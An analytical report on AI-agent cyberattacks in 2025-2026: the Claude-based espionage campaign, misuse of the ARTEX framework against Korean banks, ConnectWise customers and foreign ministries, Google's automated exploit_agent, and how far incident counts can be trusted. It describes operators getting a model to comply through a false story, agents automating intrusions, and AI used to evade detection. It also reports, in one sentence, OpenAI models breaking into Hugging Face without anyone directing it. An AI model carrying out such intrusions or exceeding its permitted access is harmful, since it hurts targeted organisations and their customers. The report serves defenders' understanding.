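The most quoted claim in the November report was that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the full report, Anthropic applies this estimate to "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an attack. In its public summary, it applies the figure to "the campaign", which sounds broader. The difference matters because building the framework took a lot of human effort. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and "what was human intensive".

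The human share of the work also depends on how one counts it. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the operator's minutes make up about 3 to 5% of the total if one pairs the shortest times together and the longest times together, compared with the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to people overall. The human share could be much higher if one included the weeks or months that someone might spend building such a framework. Anthropic based its 10 to 20% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and has not published a calculation that others could repeat.

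Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Even that is too fast for a person typing commands, so software was issuing the requests. But the speed alone doesn't show whether Claude or its operators made the important choices. The content of the requests, which only Anthropic has, would be better evidence.

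Anthropic also had only a partial view, because it could see how the group used Claude but not what people did with other tools or on paper. If they did much of their planning or checking elsewhere, the estimate of the AI's share would be too high.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, also doubts the claim, because he refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can. He asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get refusals and invented answers. But Anthropic had not claimed that Claude succeeded or obeyed 90% of the time. A model can do most of the work in a campaign and still produce many false results, and most of the roughly 30 targets do not appear to have been breached. Tentler's question about refusals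 is harder to dismiss. The operators' false story could explain why Claude complied, but nobody outside Anthropic has seen the exchanges in which it worked.

### Would a state group do this?

Some critics also thought the campaign was too conspicuous for professional spies. Gumbley (2025), in *Anthropic's 'AI espionage' disclosure*, notes their argument that state groups usually work quietly, whereas this one probed its targets noisily and quickly. mbgsec asked why Chinese attackers would run a secret system on an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones, and a researcher known as The Grugq asked much the same question.

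The attackers may have accepted the risk of exposure to get a more capable model, since they needed an agent that could work for hours and open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks. CyberScoop reported another suggestion, that they may have wanted to send a message about what was possible. No public evidence supports either explanation. Anthropic has also softened its wording about who was responsible. It first said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but in its 2026 report it described a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign.

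Whoever the attackers were, they had prompted a commercial coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. Gumbley took this to mean that protections against cyber misuse either weren't working yet or didn't exist, unlike the controls Anthropic had developed for nuclear and biological weapons. He thought both sides of the argument were missing this more useful lesson.

### Ordinary tools, unusual coordination

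Critics and Anthropic largely agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and attacking databases. heise online pointed out that existing software already let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, although it still required a lot of human expertise. Card argued that attackers hardly needed AI, since many organisations were so badly protected that simple scripts could get in.

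Critics found the campaign less remarkable because it used ordinary tools. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a group could attack major organisations with such tools, its advantage must have come from coordinating them. Lawfare agreed that open-source tools were to be expected. Klein estimated that, once the framework existed, one person could do work that previously took a team of about ten, a gain that would matter even if every step was familiar.

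In their June 2026 analysis of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with the other attackers. It had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics then in the MITRE catalogue. The median attacker used 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers had a range similar to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. GTG-1002's list of techniques alone would not have identified it as the most dangerous attacker. The researchers attributed the difference in danger to orchestration.

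They also gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. This is weaker support, because the scoring system is Anthropic's own and awards points for how much the model could contribute to the harm, so a campaign built around an AI agent was always likely to score highly. The comparison of techniques is more informative, because it shows that the campaign didn't stand out because of an unusually wide range of methods. The claim that orchestration made it stand out still depends on Anthropic's interpretation of records that others cannot see.

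The group's main advantage may have been coordination, which others could copy. The hardest part was building the framework, and a finished framework can be shared or imitated. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state groups to individuals.

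## What happened when ready-made attack frameworks became public?

The group behind the 2025 spying campaign had to build its own agent framework, which Anthropic's Jacob Klein considered the hardest part of the system. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published a free one, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was intended for penetration testing, but attackers were misusing it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, after investigators had connected it with thefts from South Korean banks. Copies were already circulating, and within ten days two other groups had used ARTEX to attack far more organisations.

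### What ARTEX does

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an operator gives ARTEX a goal in plain language, and the framework turns it into commands that specialised agents execute with little further human involvement. Some agents plan the attack and others carry it out. Together they can take an attack from scouting a target to extracting its data.

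ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. The options include frontier models such as Claude and GPT, and cheaper ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attacker-controlled copies that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. Because the model is separate, an operator can make the framework more capable by switching to a better model, without any work by the framework's author.

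ARTEX's developer said it was meant for learning and research, and for organisations testing their own systems, according to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026). That is a normal purpose for this kind of software. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) places ARTEX in a wider class of frameworks that, when misused, lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions.

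### The South Korean banks

The first thefts became known on 30 September, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). By 5 October, seven financial companies had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people. The companies included Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of South Korea's largest commercial banks.

The attackers mostly avoided the banks' core networks. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, describes how they repeatedly probed less protected systems, including those that employees, contractors and loan agents used. The three big banks had together spent nearly 124 billion won, about $92 million, on information security the year before, but they were still attacked through these weaker systems. A human attacker might not bother to check every minor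 system at several banks, but an agent can work through a long list of them and adjust its approach as it goes.

The stolen data included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. Officials found no sign that the attackers had taken anything they could use directly to make payments. However, a fraudster who knows someone's income and borrowing limit can make a scam call much more convincing.

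Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server they believe the attackers used. CrowdStrike also linked the framework to the thefts after identifying some of the attacker's infrastructure (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker combined ARTEX with models from three companies, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and also used Claude Code. A refusal from one model would therefore not necessarily have stopped the attack.

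By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, as Park (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Two weeks later, the public total had risen to 20 firms, according to Jun's *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). One of the later victims, Daishin Securities, lost information on 38,490 customers.

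The evidence does not show that ARTEX was behind all of this. President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and in mid-October regulators were still trying to establish whether a single group had carried them out. The FBI's November alert gave a figure of about 67,000 people, which matches the first seven firms and leaves out the later ones. That is probably the better number for the ARTEX campaign, although it understates what Korean financial customers lost that month.

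Weak security at the firms also made the attackers' work easier. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23.4%. Park lists missing updates, poorly supervised old systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring among the common problems. An attacker doesn't need new methods against such companies, and a framework that can check hundreds of systems for ordinary mistakes is well suited to finding these weaknesses.

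Smalley calls the thefts the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Whether they were the first depends on how one counts the 2025 campaign. Anthropic listed financial institutions among the campaign's roughly 30 targets but did not say whether any of them were breached.

### One supplier and its customers

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on a supplier that gives the attacker a way into its customers' systems. ConnectWise sells IT management software, and its Cloud Backup service backs up customers' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace data, which requires permission to access their accounts. In mid-October, attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to get into those accounts.

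Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organisations in fields ranging from aerospace to law.

Immediately before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 tried a much cruder method, guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports more than 151,000 failed attempts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and calls the campaign unsuccessful. According to Greig, nearly 98% of the activity produced a response indicating that the account was locked, so most of the guesses had little chance of working.

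The group turned to ConnectWise the next day and had far more success with stolen credentials than with guessed ones. According to Microsoft, Storm-0940 used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer areas within a cloud service). In some of them, besides signing in, the agents explored the customer's user directory, changed the permissions of privileged accounts and added credentials that would let the attackers return. ConnectWise shut down several services on Saturday 17 October and began restoring them in phases the following Wednesday.

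The attackers reached more than 2,250 customers, but the number they harmed is unknown and could be much smaller. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to" that many tenants, which readers could mistake for a count of break-ins. Kapko notes that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and that even a successful sign-in would not prove the group had viewed or stolen anything. Microsoft confirmed further activity in "multiple" customer environments without giving a number.

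It is also hard to say how much of the damage was due to AI. The attack reached so many customers largely because ConnectWise's credentials gave access to their systems, and people were exploiting suppliers in this way long before they had agents. An ordinary script could have tried the same credentials on every tenant, but it would not have decided what to do inside each one. Agents could explore many customers' systems in parallel, at night and over a weekend, while a human team would have had to choose which to examine first.

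Microsoft thought Storm-0940's wider campaign stood out for its speed. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. That is quicker than the best five-hour run on AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, though real targets may have been less well defended. Most of the group's targeting failed, but Microsoft found that the group had gained lasting, privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations". Microsoft again gave no count.

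### Two hundred targets in 11 days

A third campaign provides the clearest figures on success and failure. On 17 October, the day ConnectWise shut down its services, a group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began using ARTEX. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries through a single ARTEX controller, according to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the purpose as espionage. The company had not seen this group use AI tools before.

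The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, a European country's presidency and prime minister's office, and telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. Another 19 were American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, defence and nuclear technology.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a hidden program for keeping access. It also saw them guessing passwords or looking for credentials at at least 12 others. If one takes 200 as the number of targets, confirmed entry comes to 4.5%:

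9 ÷ 200 = 0.045.

The true success rate could be higher or lower. CrowdStrike can confirm an intrusion only where it has evidence, so it may have missed some. "More than 200" is also a minimum count of targets, and the agents may have checked some of those organisations only briefly before moving on. Even so, headlines about 200 organisations can mislead, because the campaign targeted about 18 organisations a day but had a confirmed presence in fewer than one new organisation a day.

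*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the penetration-testing firm TrustedSec, argues that autonomous frameworks can succeed by persisting and trying many things, without any new way of breaking in. VAPOR PANDA's agents mostly used familiar techniques and moved to another route when one failed. Agents that got inside a network did not always get further. In attempts the FBI records, victims' endpoint protection blocked ARTEX agents from reaching the machines that control a Windows network.

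A success rate of a few per cent can still be excellent for the attacker if trying costs very little. In one intrusion, VAPOR PANDA's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. AISI had estimated that 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developer's advertised prices. At that rate, 1.4 billion would cost about $17:

14 × $1.19 = $16.66.

The figure leaves out the other agents' work. The group's actual bill may also have been quite different, because it used DeepSeek along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. With a model as expensive as Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives about $1,190, and either amount is small for a state that wants to read a foreign ministry's email.

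VAPOR PANDA could tolerate a high failure rate, which is usually a bigger problem for spies than for criminals, because it had many useful targets. CrowdStrike described the group's established mission as developing access, and a foothold in any of several ministries or chip companies could be valuable later. In The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike says the group's basic aims stayed the same, but a small team could pursue more targets than it could have handled manually.

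### What the people contributed

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a human operator gave VAPOR PANDA's agents instructions at decision points. The operator told the agents what kinds of access to obtain and asked them to find out which machines had security software.

The human operator also supplied material that the agents might not have found. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator provided access keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail-server records. The agent used these keys, which the organisation had probably never replaced, to read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network using information from the mail and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Zorz quotes CrowdStrike's account of this. The attack's success depended on years-old stolen data at least as much as on the AI.

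VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940 had both been active since 2021, so their campaigns suggest that ARTEX helps experienced groups do more. They are weaker evidence for the common claim, made in the FBI's alert, that public frameworks let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. President Lee also said that people could now use AI to hack with ease even without specialised skills. The software does remove work that once required expertise, and a less experienced attacker could have carried out the Korean thefts, but investigators would need to know who was responsible to judge that.

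In another campaign, attackers seem to have split the work with AI in a similar way. The security company Kaspersky found them using CyberStrikeAI, an open-source alternative to ARTEX, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the link that let the AI control a machine, it secured continued access and examined that machine within two minutes. It then spent about five hours mapping the wider network. A few days later, the attackers moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in under an hour. They took over the network's main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the link.

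Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found less human involvement. The security company saw inside some attackers' ARTEX consoles, where operators instruct the agents and follow their progress. It reports that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, often with very little human help. This is compatible with the VAPOR PANDA transcripts, because an operator may leave the agents alone against a shop with an old web server and step in when they reach a foreign ministry.

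### Google's "fully automated" attack

On 16 November, Google reported what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack to run from end to end without a person taking part at any stage of the intrusion. The attack involved exploit_agent, the system that studies security updates and turns the flaws they repair into attacks. It was the main example in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which says agentic threat activity has crossed "a significant threshold".

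In exploit_agent, the result of each step went straight into the next. Earlier attackers had used AI for some of the steps between a published update and a working attack, but a person typically looked at the result and decided what to do next. The wording that Otto quotes from Google's report is a little narrower than "end to end", saying that the attackers fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Investigators also found scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing backdoors, including one that removed backdoors left by rival attackers. These scripts show that the operators had also prepared for the later stages of an intrusion, but they don't by themselves show that an agent decided when to use them.

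People still had to build and configure the system before it started. They left a note telling the user to put access keys in the configuration file instead of entering them in a chat, which suggests that the writer expected someone else to operate the system, or at least to talk to it. People also set up a server to receive victims' data, which they presumably planned to use.

Google's "first" is better understood as the first known case of attackers deliberately setting up a system to break into real targets and then letting it run. In July, OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face without anyone directing or wanting the intrusion.

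The success rate of exploit_agent is less clear than VAPOR PANDA's. The victims' data shows that it succeeded at least some of the time, but Otto does not give the number of attempts or breaches. Google's other findings suggest that many automated attempts fail. After the makers of the web programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably produced them. But a system that tests its own attacks on real websites can discard the failures and carry on.

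Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. But exploit_agent can't explain the increase, because the system starts from a published patch for a flaw the maker already knows about. Its victims are organisations that have not yet installed the patch.

### Why the withdrawal failed

ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October because of the misuse, and announced that future versions would not be public. The developer also denied responsibility for crimes others committed with the software. Storm-0940 attacked ConnectWise's customers a week later, and VAPOR PANDA began its campaign two days after that.

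Withdrawing ARTEX did not remove the copies people already had. It runs on each operator's own server and uses a model the operator chooses, so it doesn't need any service from its author. Anyone with the code could also republish it under another name. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day the original disappeared, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By 24 November, nearly 18,500 GitHub users had marked the translation as a favourite, roughly ten times as many as the original got in its first ten weeks, and other developers had copied it more than 6,900 times. The FBI also mentions archived copies, local variations and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

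Researchers tried to measure the spread of ARTEX by counting consoles visible from the open internet. Two widely reported sets of counts look contradictory at first. The first three rows below come from The Hacker News and the last two from Check Point.

| What the figure counts | Period or date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every exposed console seen | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Those that first appeared after the withdrawal | 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 |
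| Consoles online in the last week of the count | Late November | About 4,200 |
| Systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point | Up to 5 November | 2,557 |
| Systems that were live and publicly accessible | 5 November | 1,608 |

The two figures people most often compare are 8,427 and the "over 1,600" in the FBI's alert. The first is a running total that includes consoles that had long been offline, while the second is a count at a single moment. The running total also covers almost three more weeks, when 900 to 1,300 new consoles were appearing each week.

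Timing explains only part of the gap. Check Point had counted 2,557 consoles by 5 November. The other researchers had found 831 before the withdrawal, and four more weeks at 900 to 1,300 a week would have brought their total to about 4,400 to 6,000 by the same date. The rest of the gap is probably due to different methods. The larger count treats every internet address as a separate console, so it counts an operator twice if they move to a new server. That could happen often, since the median console stayed reachable for only eight days. The two teams may also have searched different parts of the internet.

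Both counts include consoles that belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and miss any that operators have hidden behind a firewall. They clearly show the direction of change but are a less reliable measure of the number of attackers. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August. About 90% of the total appeared after the developer had tried to withdraw the software.

Some of the later growth would probably have happened without the withdrawal, so this doesn't prove that the withdrawal made things worse. Ten new consoles a week in August would account for only about 45 of the 831 earlier ones. If July was similarly quiet, nearly all the rest appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at an average of about 145 a week, so use was already growing quickly. News of the Korean thefts then introduced ARTEX to a much larger audience, including security teams that wanted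 to study it.

Attackers would have had alternatives even if the withdrawal had succeeded. Google saw them using two other open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in activity targeting an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. ARTEX was the newest of the public frameworks that The Hacker News compared, but already by far the most widely deployed. Google also found a China-linked group building a private framework, probably for espionage. Nobody could count deployments of that framework by searching for a public console.

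## How common are these attacks, and how far can the reports be trusted?

AI-directed attacks became more common in the autumn of 2026, but nobody has published a reliable count of them. British and American agencies describe many incidents without giving numbers. Japan's privacy regulator counts leaks of personal data but doesn't record whether the attacker used AI.

### Warnings without numbers

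The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns attackers who use agent frameworks such as ARTEX. Organisations in several sectors were reporting such incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Some incidents caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The NCSC treats the use of AI as established, but gives neither a total nor an earlier figure for comparison.

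Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This report and the NCSC's post can both be true, because the attackers in the post were using old kinds of weakness and didn't need the newly found flaws. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in attacks overall. If a gang that used to break in by hand switches to ARTEX and attacks the same number of companies, only the AI-assisted total goes up.

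The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, and the FBI uses the term because an executive order directs agencies to do so (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports it had received, so it had evidence of AI use in at least some cases. But it named no victims and gave no count (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

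A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agent frameworks. The incidents affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA did not separate attempts from break-ins, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

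There is no list of confirmed cases, and AI may not have been behind every recent breach. Greig mentions breaches at the departments of Defense, Justice and Agriculture, the US courts and several other bodies, but does not say that AI played a part in each one. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, links breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, an education nonprofit, to these frameworks. Skinner reports that officials blamed technical faults, not attacks, for most of the outages that hit American agencies and Microsoft services in the autumn weeks before the FBI's warning.

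In late November, Switzerland's cyber agency said it had confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion, affecting organisations in at least two sectors. That is a small number compared with the American and British warnings, but the Swiss statement is more exact because it refers to cases where investigators had established what the AI did.

The security industry's best-known annual surveys came out too early to measure the autumn's rise. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from many contributing organisations, and *M-Trends* draws on investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Both cover an earlier period and normally appear in spring, so the 2026 editions cover cases from before ARTEX existed. They can still serve as a baseline.

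### Japan's October reports

Japanese companies must report many kinds of personal data leak within three to five days of discovering them. The figures below come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access. The daily averages are calculated from its totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day | Number of people affected still unknown |
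|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's. Reports were already high in the earlier months. The commission received 1,256 in the previous financial year, or about 105 a month, and April's figure was well above that average, three months before anyone could download ARTEX.

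The commission does not mention AI. The link to AI comes from commentary such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools. The timing is consistent with this, since ARTEX was spreading quickly in September and October, but other causes could have contributed.

One is the way the commission counts. If a company hands its customers' data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the same event, so an attack on a large supplier can produce many reports. In November, for example, an attack on KARTE, a Japanese online service for businesses, caused data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each of them had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October.

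A private survey by MM Research Institute suggests that attacks on suppliers did increase. Jiji Press reports in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) that breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses stayed below 10 a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds that the institute counted that month. The institute's November total is much lower than the commission's for half of October, so the two are clearly counting different things. But both counts rose sharply at about the same time, so the increase is unlikely to be only a product of the commission's method.

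The dates in the table show when the commission received reports, which may be long after the break-ins. News of the bank thefts in South Korea could have led Japanese companies to check their systems and find older intrusions. The figures are also preliminary and include suspected leaks, some of which may turn out to be false alarms.

The total also leaves out reports that go through other ministries, including most from finance and telecommunications, which makes it too low. The widely quoted figure of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains.

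Companies that help victims recover from attacks reported a smaller rise. They saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to a Reuters report cited by Greig. These figures again cover breaches of every kind, and they may understate the increase because a firm whose staff are fully occupied can't take on five times as many cases.

### How investigators decide that AI was involved

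Investigators sometimes find the attackers' own files. For example, CrowdStrike recovered operators' instructions to their agents, and Google obtained the code of exploit_agent. More often, investigators have only the victim's records and must infer AI use from the attacker's behaviour. The FBI looks for very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered passwords.

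Relying on these signs can produce both false positives and false negatives. Ordinary scripts, which attackers have used for decades, can also send requests faster than any person. An agent that works slowly, or a model that only advises a human, may leave nothing in the victim's records that looks like AI. Looking for these signs works best for agents that move quickly and try many things, so any count based on them will over-represent such attacks.

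Any count also depends on what qualifies as an AI attack. In its December notice, the FBI warns that attackers can trick a company's internal AI tools into taking unauthorised actions. Such an intrusion counts if the definition covers any case in which an AI system acted for the attacker, but not if the attackers must have supplied their own agent.

### What published cases leave out

AI companies have the most direct evidence of AI use, but only for their own models. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's 2026 study all belonged to Claude users the company had caught and banned. Much of the ARTEX activity ran on DeepSeek's models, so it would never appear in Anthropic's records. A count based on one provider's customers can also change just because attackers switch providers.

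Security companies see many victims, but mainly those who buy their products or call them in. They also profit when people worry about attacks, so readers have reason to look for details that outsiders can check. Critics found such details missing from Anthropic's November 2025 report. The profit motive doesn't make the companies' findings false, though. CrowdStrike, for example, published how few of VAPOR PANDA's targets it had confirmed as breached, a figure that a company interested only in frightening customers could have left out.

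Governments have less of a commercial motive, but they issue warnings to make organisations act. A phrase such as "numerous incidents" can prompt action, but readers can't use it to estimate how often attacks happen. Agencies may also have good reasons to withhold numbers, such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation.

Publishers also choose striking cases, as Anthropic did for its 2026 report, and journalists are more likely to cover an attack on a foreign ministry than a failed attempt on a small shop. These choices make successful and highly automated attacks seem more typical than they are. The figures from Japan are valuable partly because the law, rather than an editor, determines which cases they include.

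### The attacks nobody finds

An AI-directed intrusion enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises the AI's part in it and publishes the finding. Intrusions that attackers hide well are therefore missing from every dataset.

The number of known cases is lower than the number of attacks, but a rise in known cases still indicates a rise in attacks if defenders notice about the same share of intrusions each month.

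It is much more serious for judging concealment, because the missing cases are the successful ones. Suppose that attackers carry out 1,000 AI-directed intrusions, of which 800 are noisy and 200 are quiet. If defenders find 90% of the noisy ones and 20% of the quiet ones, the public record will contain:

800 × 0.9 = 720 noisy intrusions

200 × 0.2 = 40 quiet intrusions

Suppose quiet intrusions make up 20% of all intrusions but only about 5% of the known cases. If the number of quiet intrusions then doubled from 200 to 400, the record would gain only 40 cases. These figures are invented, but the same kind of distortion arises whenever quiet attacks are harder to find. Nobody can calculate from published cases alone how often AI helps attackers escape notice, because every published case is one that somebody discovered.

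According to Martin, the NCSC considers the activity of current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future frameworks may put more emphasis on stealth. The agency is well placed to describe the attacks that organisations report to it, but it can't know how many quieter ones they have missed.

Evidence from the attackers' side can fill part of the gap. A server that an attacker has left exposed may contain data from victims who never noticed a break-in, and investigators can compare the victims they find there with the cases they already knew about. This evidence still over-represents careless attackers, because careful ones are less likely to leave a server exposed.

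### Has AI changed who can attack?

People who agree that attacks have increased disagree about what has changed. Some think AI has changed who can carry out an intrusion and how many organisations one attacker can reach, while others think it has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

Italy's cybersecurity agency supports the first view. It investigated attacks in which one agent coordinated five others and together they compromised many systems within hours, without human help. According to Otto, the agency concluded that such frameworks give less experienced attackers power and reach they could rarely achieve before. The FBI made a similar claim in its November alert on ARTEX.

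There is some evidence for this among the known attackers, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates who may not have understood the networks they were stealing from. But the best-documented ARTEX campaigns came from experienced groups, and beginners still seem to struggle. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray expects a bigger change if someone sells the frameworks as a ready-to-use service, as ransomware gangs have done with their software.

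CISA and the NCSC lean towards the second view. CISA says attackers use the frameworks to work faster and against more organisations, but that the frameworks "do not change" attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

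Most public cases fit this description. The attacks on Korean banks, ConnectWise's customers and foreign ministries relied heavily on neglected systems, stolen credentials and guessed passwords. There are exceptions. Greig mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used CAIRN, another public framework, to discover a zero-day while breaching several Asian universities. One such case doesn't overturn the agencies' general conclusion, but their phrase "do not change" is too absolute, especially now that the best models can find unknown flaws when tested.

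The two views overlap more than they seem to. CISA itself says that attackers are reaching more organisations and trying more varied routes. The NCSC says that the agents' tools offer typical attackers no new capability, but also calls the frameworks "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the individual tools are old and the gain comes from software that runs them quickly, thoroughly and cheaply.

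A large enough change in scale can also change who is at risk. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced mostly uniform automated scanning. As Zorz (2026) explains in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Roth thinks agents remove this limit because they make it practical to examine an ordinary organisation's forgotten websites and custom software. An old weakness could then put an organisation at greater risk even if attack methods stay the same.

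The Japanese figures allow a rough test of Roth's argument. If agents were mainly bringing small organisations within reach, small leaks might make up a growing share of the total. Among reports where the number of people was known, leaks affecting up to 100,000 people accounted for 94% in April and 93% in early October, while the number of reports rose sharply. This doesn't support Roth's argument, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the lowest category is very broad and a small company can hold data on many people.

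On this evidence, the claim about scale is well supported. The claim about inexperienced attackers is plausible but much less certain, because investigators have identified too few of the people behind the autumn's attacks to know how skilled they were.

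## How do attackers use AI to avoid detection, and does it work?

Among the attackers Anthropic has caught, the most common reason for using AI is to avoid detection. The results are mixed. AI can disguise malicious software quickly and repeatedly, but agents that carry out an intrusion tend to produce a lot of suspicious activity and write down what they are doing. Some recent attackers seem to have succeeded despite this because they finished before anyone responded.

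### What 832 banned accounts asked for

The best figures come from a study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose these from all the accounts banned in that period because the records were detailed enough to identify the attackers' techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of the MITRE catalogue.

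| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Making files harder to detect or analyse | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (going from machine to machine inside a network) | 6.5% |

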